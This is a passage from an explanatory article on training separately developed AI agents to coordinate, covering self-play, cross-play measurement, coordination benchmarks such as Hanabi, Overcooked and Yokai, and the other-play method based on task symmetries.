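# Choosing joint training targets for AI agents that are trained separately and deployed together

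## The problem of training apart and acting together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to act in a shared environment. Usually one developer trains all the agents together, and each agent then works with the partners it had in training. Deployed agents, however, often have to work with partners they did not train with. Vehicles from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve meet on the same roads, and coding software such as Cursor puts agents built on different providers' large language models (LLMs) to work on the same code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives both as examples of agents that must coordinate with independently developed partners.

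When separately trained agents fail to work together, the cause is often a difference in conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis (1969) in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among several alternatives. For example, driving on the left works because everybody else does it, and driving on the right would have worked as well. Agents that learn together develop conventions without anybody choosing them, and an agent from another training run may have learned the opposite ones.

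*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents fail, includes a small driving experiment on the effect of such a clash. The experimenters fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on opposite rules for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Because the experimenters planted the opposite conventions on purpose, the results measure the effect of a clash but not how often separate training produces one.

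A developer who trains alone must therefore decide how its own agent and a partner outside its control should behave together, and train its agent toward that joint behaviour. The developer's training target is this joint behaviour, or the objective that specifies it.

### Policies, returns and the Dec-POMDP

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents share an environment. At each step, each agent sees the environment's state only through its own observation, which is partial and may be noisy, and all the agents choose their actions at the same time. Their combined action moves the environment to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and every agent receives the same reward. The task is cooperative because the agents share this reward, and decentralised because each agent can act only on what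 it has itself seen and done.

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, collects these parts in a tuple, which in slightly plainer notation reads:

$$(I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma)$$

- $I$ is the set of agents.
- $S$ is the set of states, together with a probability distribution $b_0$ over the starting state.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$; one action from each agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
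- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive.
- $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the task ends.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor; below 1, it makes later rewards count for less.

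An agent's history is the record of its own actions and observations so far. A policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that gives agent $i$'s action, or its action probabilities, from that history. A joint policy $\pi$ holds one policy for every agent, so with two agents $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Its return is the discounted reward that the team can expect when both agents follow it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big]$$

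Even very small tasks allow many joint policies. By Amato's way of counting, an agent with two actions and two possible observations can meet seven observation histories in a three-step task. It therefore has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and two such agents have $128^2 = 16{,}384$ joint policies. More than one of these may have the highest return.

A learning rule is a procedure that takes the description of a task and returns a joint policy. Training usually involves chance, if only in a neural network's random starting weights, so the same rule can return different joint policies on different runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by defining a learning algorithm as a map from a task to a probability distribution over joint policies. Two developers can thus agree on the rule and still end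 up with agents that do not work well together.

A best response to a fixed partner $\pi_2$ is a policy $\pi_1$ that maximizes $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium, for games in general, as a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. When agents share a reward, any joint policy with the highest possible return is an equilibrium, because if one agent could do better by changing its policy alone, the return would not be the highest possible. Two agents can also be in an equilibrium with a lower return, which neither can improve by changing its policy alone.

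### Self-play and the lever game

The ordinary way to train a cooperative team is self-play (SP), in which the learner controls all the agents and improves them together. For two agents, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write its objective as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The value of $J$ depends on both agents' policies. Whether swerving right is good, for example, depends on what the oncoming vehicle does. A developer who plans to deploy only the first agent must therefore still train $\pi_1$ with some partner, and the choice of partner amounts to an assumption about the stranger it will meet.

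Treutlein and colleagues describe a procedure in which each principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, trains a joint policy and discards all but one of its agents. Suppose developer A trains $\pi^A$ and keeps the first agent, while developer B trains $\pi^B$ and keeps the second. When deployed together, these two agents earn $J(\pi^A_1, \pi^B_2)$. Neither developer maximised this return, because each trained its agent with a partner that it then discarded.

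Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that has ten levers. Two players each pull one lever, once, without communicating. If they pull the same lever, the team receives a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they receive nothing. The players share no labels for the levers, so they cannot settle on "the first one" or "the red one".

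There are ten equilibria in which both players always pull one particular lever, nine with a return of 1 and one with a return of 0.9. Self-play seeks the highest return and so ends at one of the nine, and the accidents of the run decide which. Within the run this does no harm. Both agents have learned the same lever and the training score is 1. Now take one agent from each of two separate runs. If every one of the nine levers is equally likely to come out of training, the second agent pulls the first agent's lever with probability 1/9, and the expected return is

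$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 + \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0 \approx 0.11$$

Each pair scores either 1 or 0, and 0.11 is the average over many pairs. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds (the starting values for a run's random numbers). The self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, strangers could do no better than pull at random and score 0.1 on average. They can coordinate on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest by its reward, but successful self-play never picks it. More computing power or a better optimiser would not help, because a more thorough search for the highest return only makes each run more certain to end on a lever that gives 1. The fault is in the objective, which Hu and colleagues change in their proposed learning rule, other-play.

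Physical tasks can have the same structure. Treutlein and colleagues imagine robots that must avoid collisions by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Each self-play run would settle at random on swerving left or right, so robots from separate runs would crash half the time. Agents that see different things also form conventions about what signals mean. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, Hu and colleagues found a self-play agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

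Separate training does not always cause this problem. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five self-play runs succeeded about as often with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. This is good evidence that self-play need not produce fragile conventions, but weaker evidence about mixed traffic, since all five runs used the same method and differed only in their random seeds.

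If two agents want the same thing, one can announce its intended action and the other can follow, and neither has a reason to lie. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accepts this and expects better communication to remove many coordination failures, but it makes exceptions for split-second decisions and settings where communication takes too many resources. Two vehicles closing on each other at speed may well have too little time to communicate.

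### Why two-player zero-sum games escape

Self-play became well known through its success in chess, Go and two-player poker, which are zero-sum games: one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a developer can train both sides and then discard one without any disadvantage.

In a two-player zero-sum game, strategies from different equilibria can be paired and still form an equilibrium, a property Nash called interchangeability. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) give a short argument for this in *Lecture 12*. A maxminimiser is a strategy whose worst-case payoff is at least as high as that of any other strategy. In these games, both strategies in any equilibrium are maxminimisers, and every equilibrium gives the first player the same payoff, $v$. Suppose two separate training runs produce the equilibria $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, and $x$ then plays against $y'$. Because $x$ is a maxminimiser,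 the first player gets at least $v$ against any opponent. Because $y'$ is also a maxminimiser, the first player gets at most $v$. The payoff is therefore exactly $v$, and $(x, y')$ is also an equilibrium.

The strategy $x$ does equally well against every optimal opponent. An agent that plays it may fail to exploit a weak opponent, but its expected payoff never falls below $v$.

Nash's paper also contains a game without the property. Two players each choose between two options, and both get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Both ways of matching are equilibria, but if the players follow different ones, they each get −10, and Nash labels the game "unsolvable". Either player can guarantee an expected −4.5, whatever the other does, by choosing at random with equal odds. That is much worse than the 1 each would get if they shared a habit of choosing the same option.

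### Three situations

A developer should choose an agent's training partner based on what the developer can assume about the unfamiliar partner the agent will meet in deployment. Researchers have worked with three different assumptions.

The most favourable case is that the partner's developer has agreed in advance to use the same learning rule. This is called zero-shot coordination (ZSC) because the agents must succeed at their first meeting. Hu and colleagues ask which rule independent designers should agree on if their agents will meet in tasks that nobody can list in advance. Their example is autonomous vehicles from several firms in novel traffic situations. The example fits the shared-reward model fairly well because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes, a collision would hurt both vehicles far more than risky overtaking could benefit either.

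Firms would agree on a rule rather than a policy because a policy covers only one task, while a rule also covers tasks that come up later. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, accordingly let the parties agree on the algorithm beforehand but communicate nothing else. Treutlein and colleagues would set a stricter limit, letting the parties share high-level ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code, because with enough shared detail the parties could still fix an arbitrary convention.

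Often the developers have no agreement, and an agent's partner may have been trained by any method. Research on ad hoc teamwork assumes this situation, and its standard example is a robot that joins an existing team to play soccer. A coding agent that works with other providers' agents is in much the same position if the providers have no common rule. Its developer then wants a best response to the partners it expects, even if they were poorly trained to work with strangers. In the lever game, if those partners come from self-play, the best response is to pull one of the levers worth 1, for an average reward of 0.11. Pulling the 0.9 lever would give no reward, because no partner pulls it.

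Ad hoc teamwork also usually lets an agent learn about its teammates while they work together, whereas ZSC in its pure form fixes the policy before the agents meet. The two are therefore tested differently. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) separates cross-play (XP), which pairs agents from separate runs of one algorithm, from a harder version that pairs agents from different algorithms.

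The assumption that agents share a reward fails when their principals prefer different outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes two companies that separately train systems to negotiate on their behalf and then deploy them without coordinating. Both companies gain from a deal, but each prefers terms that favour it. Giving the two agents the same instructions does not remove the conflict. If each is told to win the same prize, only one can, whereas agents with a shared reward would win or lose together.

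There are now two returns, $J_1$ and $J_2$, instead of one return $J$, and there may be no joint policy that is best for both. The principals in a bargaining problem like the companies' negotiation disagree about which good outcome to choose, whereas nobody in the lever game minds which lever the players settle on. Each company may train its agent toward a division it sincerely considers fair, and if the two ideas of fairness differ, the agents can fail to reach a deal that both companies wanted.

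## Measuring the gap between self-play and cross-play

The perfect self-play scores in the lever game did not reveal that agents from different runs would fail together. To detect such failures before deployment, developers use cross-play, in which they repeat the training, exchange partners between runs and compare the scores. Hu and colleagues describe this as a proxy for whether a training method could work with people that requires extra computing time but no human players.

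### The cross-play matrix

Suppose two training runs produce the joint policies $\pi^A$ and $\pi^B$. Exchanging partners creates two new teams, because either run can supply the first agent. The cross-play score is the average of their returns:

$$XP(\pi^A, \pi^B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi^A_1, \pi^B_2) + J(\pi^B_1, \pi^A_2)\big]$$

The two returns can differ if the agents have different jobs, for instance if only one of them can see which dish they have to cook.

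With $m$ runs, the results fill an $m \times m$ matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $J(\pi^i_1, \pi^j_2)$, the return when run $i$ supplies the first agent and run $j$ the second. The diagonal therefore holds the self-play scores, and every other entry is a score between strangers. The two averages are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} J(\pi^i_1, \pi^i_2), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi^i_1, \pi^j_2)$$

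and the SP-XP gap is $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a small game that shows how this works. Two players each choose one of three actions, once and at the same time. If both choose the first action, or both choose the second, the team gets 2. If one chooses the first and the other the second, it gets −2. If either player chooses the third action, the team gets 1. Self-play seeks the 2 and so settles on the first or the second action. Suppose that runs A and C settle on the first and run B on the second:

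| | Second agent from A | Second agent from B | Second agent from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent from A | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| First agent from B | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| First agent from C | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 2. The other six entries add up to −4, so the cross-play average is about −0.67 and the gap is about 2.67. Agents that always chose the third action would score only 1 in self-play, but they would also score 1 in cross-play, so their gap would be zero.

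A gap of zero does not mean that the agents perform well. In the same game, agents that choose among the three actions at random have an expected score of 5/9, or about 0.56, with any partner. Their gap is therefore also zero, but they do worse than agents that always choose the third action. A developer should compare methods by their cross-play average and use the gap to measure how much of the self-play score depends on familiar partners.

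### Why the usual error bars are too small

If each run in this game is equally likely to settle on the first or the second action, the cross-play average over a very large number of runs is 0. With only three runs, the average is never 0. It is 2 if all three runs agree, which happens with probability 1/4, and −0.67 if they split two to one, as above.

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the off-diagonal entries, as if each entry were a separate measurement. For the matrix above, this gives a standard error of 0.84. If all three runs had agreed, the estimate would be 0, and the developer would report perfect coordination with no uncertainty. The true standard deviation of a three-run average in this game is about 1.15. The usual estimate is too small because the six entries come from only three runs, so if run B had learned the other action, four of the six would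 have changed together.

Forkel and colleagues show that the off-diagonal mean is still a sound estimate and that only the error estimate is biased. They correct the bias by using each run in only one pairing, which gives $m$ independent cross-play scores from $2m$ runs. The standard error is the standard deviation of those scores divided by $\sqrt{m}$. This correction requires many training runs. Ten runs fill 90 off-diagonal cells but make only five independent pairs, and a single run of their two-player Hanabi agents took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor. They used the usual estimate for their own main Hanabi results, partly because of the computation required and partly to match earlier work.

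A few bad runs can also have a large effect on cross-play scores. For one of Wolski and colleagues' programs, three of eight runs produced clearly weaker agents. Those runs appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so a full matrix would show many low scores caused by the same three runs.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Most cross-play experiments use one of three games. In Hanabi, a team of two to five players builds a stack of cards in each colour, in ascending order, without seeing their own cards. They can communicate only through a limited supply of truthful hints about colour or number. A perfect game scores 25, and in the version most researchers use, a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0. Because hints are scarce, players gain a lot by giving them extra meanings.

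Overcooked is a simplified version of a video game about a restaurant kitchen. Two cooks move around a grid, put onions in a pot, fetch a plate and carry the soup to a delivery point, and both get the same reward for each delivery. The standard set has five kitchen layouts. Some are so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way, and in one the cooks are separated and must pass things across a counter. Both cooks can see everything.

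In Yokai, players must group face-down cards by colour. The full game has 16 cards in four colours. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then either reveals a hint card or places one on top of a face-down card. A hint can show several colours, and it need not be true. A player may also end the game at the start of a turn. If every colour then forms one connected group, the team gets 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each hint card revealed but not placed, and 1 for each hint placed correctly. It loses 1 point for each hint placed wrongly. Teams that stop early therefore earn much more, but they lose if they have misjudged the cards.

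Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, built the computer version of Yokai because Hanabi had become too easy to measure the gap well. The best methods now score almost as well across seeds in Hanabi as in self-play, and both scores are close to the maximum. In Yokai, three of these methods each had a lasting gap, and the method that ranked best in Hanabi did not rank best. A zero gap can also be worthless. When Forkel and colleagues increased a training setting that rewards random behaviour in Yokai, the gap closed only once the agents were too random to learn the game properly.

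### Same program, same rule or no agreement

The meaning of a cross-play score depends on how the training of the paired agents differed. In inter-seed cross-play, the agents come from the same program and differ only in their random seeds, as when one firm retrains its agent or several firms run the same published code. In cross-implementation cross-play, the agents come from different programs that follow the same learning rule, as when firms agree on a rule but each writes its own code. In inter-algorithm cross-play, the agents are trained with different learning rules, as when firms have no agreement.

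Cross-implementation cross-play is the closest match to zero-shot coordination, but nearly all published tests are inter-seed. Hu and colleagues also varied the neural network, but few others have done even that. Wolski and colleagues checked whether inter-seed tests, which take less work, are a good substitute. They used the game Yokai and other-play, a learning rule that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary labels. They wrote 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type, weight initialization, learning-rate schedule and discount factor, and trained each one eight times to produce 176 policies.

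They then dropped 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play. This filter is reasonable because a real developer can check its own self-play score and would not release an agent that had failed to learn the game. Among the other 11, strangers from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and strangers from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Writing the code differently seems to have lowered scores very little, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a true loss of a few tenths of a point.

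The result supports the use of inter-seed tests for other-play in Yokai, but the study covers only that game, one coordination rule and one underlying learning algorithm. One team also wrote all 22 implementations, and independent teams might differ in ways that it did not think to vary. For example, other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues note that listing all of them is generally impractical in a complex game. They used colour swaps and rotations of the grid. Another firm might choose a different list, and Wolski and colleagues do not report varying the list.

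Agents trained with different algorithms can score far lower together than agents from separate runs of the same algorithm. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) collected 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had every pair play 2,500 games. One of the algorithms, off-belief learning, trains agents not to read conventions into a partner's past moves. Its agents averaged an excellent 24.2 both in self-play and with agents from other runs of the same algorithm, a gap of zero, but only 5.2 with agents from the other eight algorithms. Lucas and Allen suggest that separate runs of off-belief learning all arrive at the same policy, which may not suit agents from other algorithms. The best average with other algorithms was 14.2, for agents that had trained with a partner playing in many styles, but those agents scored only 22.5 in self-play, less than most of the others.

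These inter-algorithm scores depend heavily on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 92 were built on the same base method, and the algorithms could rank differently in another pool. A pool full of agents designed to play with strangers would also inflate the scores of all of them. To reduce this bias, Lucas and Allen calculated a second score using only partners from three algorithms not designed for unfamiliar teammates. The agents trained with a varied partner still came first, but their average was only 7.4, and off-belief learning fell to 1.0.

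### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar states

A large gap can arise because the agents have learned conflicting conventions, or because an agent fails when its partner does something harmless that never happened in training, such as putting a plate on a different counter. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes, first with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and must press one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one pet and an even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. He can always win by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

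Ten pairs trained by self-play failed when they swapped partners. Each Alice had settled on certain buttons, and her Bob had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices. The cross-play matrix of the self-play pairs looks like one caused by clashing conventions, but training Bob on more bulbs fixes the problem.

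Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play from unusual starting positions. To find these positions, they let all the agents in the second group play with each other, saved every tenth state of the games, and started the next round of training from the saved states. They repeated this ten times. The agents only ever learned from games with their own partners, so they had no chance to learn a stranger's habits by practising with it. The average scores were:

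| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the layouts had hardly any gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states and that the game is a poor test of coordination. The evidence is weaker in Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but a gap of 71 points remained, and in Counter Circuit, where 44 points remained. Some of the remaining gap may well come from conflicting conventions. The experiment is also more useful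 for diagnosing the problem than as a method for separate firms to copy, because all ten agents drew their starting positions from one shared collection.

The distinction affects which training target to choose. A developer working alone can address unfamiliar states by training the same policy on a wider range of situations. If the conventions clash, the developer has to train toward a different joint policy, because more practice with the same convention does not help.

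Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that conventions would matter more. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, the recipe changes, and in the new layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make. In some layouts, that cook can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe to both. Self-play agents avoid this penalty by inventing signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. In the simpler of these layouts, self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with agents they hadn't trained with, because wrong dishes lose points. Varying the starting positions raised the second score only to −17, so the conventions themselves caused a large part of the gap in this layout.

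Some of the new layouts separate the causes less well. In Demo Cook Simple, the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner carries and puts in the pot. Training from varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, while other-play reached 47. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses this layout to test whether agents communicate better when they can see what their partner is paying attention to. Since wider experience alone helps so much here, a new method should beat agents trained from varied starts before anyone credits it with better communication. The layout also shows why a small gap is not enough. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, scored 22 in self-play and 1 with strangers. Its gap was less than half that of the agents with varied starts, but it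 did very badly with both kinds of partner.

### Testing with human-like partners

Cross-play between artificial agents is sometimes a poor proxy for play with people. Lucas and Allen cite an experiment by Siu and colleagues in which people disliked playing Hanabi with an agent that had an excellent inter-seed score, and strongly preferred an agent that had not been optimised for that score. But experiments with people are slow, costly and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides artificial partners that play Hanabi as people do.

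They began with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site and trained networks to imitate the players' moves. Pure imitation was fragile. When one of the two-player imitators played with a copy of itself, about 11% of games ended with a score of zero, because the agent had no idea what to do in positions missing from the data. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the imitators by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human habits. Training minimised

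$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{imitation}} \,\|\, \pi^{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the imitator's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The zero-score games fell to 0.1%. The resulting agent, called a human proxy, still predicted 63% of the moves in human games it had not seen, 3 percentage points fewer than the pure imitator. The proxies also gave hints about as often as the human players did.

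The proxies stay on a server so that developers cannot train with them. A developer registers the experiment in advance and gets one evaluation of 1,000 games. The challenge provides only 3,079 human games for training, to encourage methods that need little human data. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves.

In the two-player game, the proxies average 22.76 with each other. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, came closest of the methods tested, with 21.04. An agent trained as a best response to an imitation of the released games scored 19.41, other-play scored 13.91 and plain self-play scored 10.16. Other-play had a median of 19, so at least half of its games went well and a minority of very low scores pulled down the mean. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 9.91 when its prompt described the players' conventions and 5.43 when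 it did not, over only 100 games. Pure imitation of the released games predicted human play better than any other entrant but had the worst score, 2.12.

Off-belief learning, which did so well here, had averaged 5.2 with the other algorithms in Lucas and Allen's pool. The two experiments used slightly different versions of it, but the size of the difference suggests that a claim that an agent works with unfamiliar partners means little unless the developer specifies which partners. The human proxies are also a narrow group, because all the games in their training data follow one family of conventions popular on a single website, although Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine these conventions in many ways. They have not yet had people play with the proxies, which they regard as the ultimate test of whether the proxies are a good substitute.

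## Targets that do not depend on arbitrary labels

In the lever game, self-play agents from separate runs fail to coordinate because each run settles on one of nine interchangeable levers. Other-play, the learning rule that Hu and colleagues proposed in response, scores a joint policy by how well it would do if the partner had settled on a different interchangeable option. To use it, a developer must first identify which options are interchangeable.

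### Symmetries of a task

A symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ that sends each state, action and observation to exactly one counterpart (possibly itself) and leaves the task unchanged. In the notation of the Dec-POMDP, this means that for all states, joint actions and joint observations

$$b_0(\phi(s)) = b_0(s), \qquad T(\phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a}), \phi(s')) = T(s, \mathbf{a}, s'),$$

$$R(\phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = R(s, \mathbf{a}), \qquad O(\phi(\mathbf{o}) \mid \phi(\mathbf{a}), \phi(s')) = O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s').$$

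If some actions are legal only in certain states, $\phi$ must also turn legal actions into legal ones.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move up, down, left or right in a room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the room top to bottom is a symmetry, provided that "up" and "down" also change places. Forkel and colleagues' version of the definition also requires a symmetry to preserve the starting distribution $b_0$. If the robot always starts in the bottom left corner, the flip moves the start to the top left, so the flip is not a symmetry under this definition.

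A symmetry also turns each policy into another policy. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi_i)$ does in the relabelled situation what $\pi_i$ did in the original one:

$$\phi(\pi_i)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi_i(a \mid \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the agent's history. Suppose the robot's policy is to go up first from the bottom left corner but right first from the top left corner. After the flip, the policy is to go right first from the bottom left and down first from the top left. Both versions reach the goal equally fast, but they are different policies. A policy that always starts with the vertical move would come out of the flip unchanged. If every symmetry of the task maps a joint policy to itself, so that $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for all $\phi$, the joint policy is symmetry-equivariant.

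In Hanabi, the symmetries are the $5! = 120$ ways of rearranging the five colours. A team that hints red to mean "discard your first card" breaks this symmetry, because blue would have worked just as well. Equivariant players can still use colour. For example, if a player always hints the colour of the card its partner should play next, the hint changes with the card and no colour has a special meaning.

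### The other-play objective

Self-play maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-play relabels the partner's policy with a symmetry drawn at random from the set $\Phi$ of all symmetries, each with equal probability, and maximises the expected return:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Although only the partner's policy changes in this formula, the result is the same as if each agent had drawn its own relabelling independently. Hu and colleagues show this in two steps:

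$$\begin{aligned} J_{OP}(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big] \\ &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_1(\phi(\pi_2)))\big] \\ &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2))\big] \end{aligned}$$

The second line applies another symmetry, $\phi_1$, to both agents. This cannot change the return, because the agents are still playing the same game with different labels. In the third line, $\phi_2$ is the combination of $\phi_1$ and $\phi$. Combining two symmetries gives another symmetry, and every symmetry can be undone, so for any fixed $\phi_1$, as $\phi$ runs through all the symmetries, $\phi_2$ also takes each one exactly once. This makes $\phi_2$ uniformly random and independent of $\phi_1$.

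The last line describes what happens when two developers train agents separately and the agents are then paired. If nothing in the task distinguishes a policy from its relabelled versions, each developer's run ends at one of them by chance. Other-play therefore directly maximises the cross-play score, as long as the runs differ only by a relabelling.

In the lever game, the symmetries are the $9! = 362{,}880$ rearrangements of the levers worth 1, and all of them leave the 0.9 lever where it is. Suppose the first agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. When the second agent pulls one of the other nine, the random relabelling makes each of them equally likely, so it matches the first agent's choice with probability 1/9. The objective is therefore

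$$J_{OP} = 0.9\,pq + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)(1-q)$$

This expression is linear in $p$ and in $q$, so it reaches its maximum where each is 0 or 1. If neither agent ever pulls the 0.9 lever, the value is 1/9, or about 0.11. If both always pull it, the value is 0.9, the maximum. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the other-play agents scored 0.9 both with the partners they trained with and with agents they had not trained with.

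Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is an equilibrium among learning rules. If one developer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too, and no other equilibrium gives a higher return. The proof assumes that the developers share no labels, so any rule they use must return all the relabelled versions of a policy with equal probability. Other-play finds the best policy under that restriction. People often coordinate through shared labels, as when two friends who lose each other in New York both go to the same famous place. Developers that share this kind of knowledge, such as which side of the road people drive on locally, could do better by using it than by treating left and right as interchangeable.

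### Training with random relabellings

A developer can turn almost any self-play program into other-play by relabeling each agent's observations and actions. At the start of each episode, the program draws a separate random symmetry of the game for each agent. It uses this symmetry to relabel what the agent observes and to translate the agent's actions back into the game's original labels. The agents update their policies as they would in self-play.

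In Hanabi, for example, one player might see red cards as green while its partner sees them as yellow. If the first player chooses to hint green, the game gives a hint about red, and the partner sees a hint about yellow. The colours are reassigned in the next episode. The players therefore cannot learn that a green hint means "discard", because when one player hints green, the other sees green only by chance.

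Agents trained with other-play can still learn arbitrary conventions that treat all colours alike. Hu and colleagues' best agent from plain other-play mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or to narrow down what a card was in combination with a later number hint. The agent that worked worst with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours does not change either convention, so training with random colours did nothing to prevent the clash.

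### Hanabi in 2020

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on top of a method called the simplified action decoder, then the strongest for learning Hanabi by self-play. They also tried a variant with an extra training task, in which the agent had to predict whether each of its own cards was playable, discardable or neither for certain. For each of the four combinations, they trained 12 two-player models, three seeds for each of four network designs. The average scores, out of a possible 25, were:

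| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Base method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Base method with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the base method's cross-play score by almost 13 points, with almost no loss in self-play. The prediction task raised it by 15 points without using any symmetries, perhaps because it encouraged agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Adding other-play to the prediction task raised the score by another 4.4 points, or 1.4 excluding the weakest model in each group. With other-play alone, the smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while larger ones developed different strategies in different runs.

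Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent, using the same decks for both. The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points already earned when a third mistake ended the game. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. The self-play agent could cooperate with other machines, averaging 20.99 points with agents trained from other seeds. The test was small, and the other-play agent was also trained with the prediction task, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of other-play alone.

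These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Forkel and colleagues report a two-player cross-play record of about 24.45, from a method that uses no list of symmetries.

### Building the symmetry into the network

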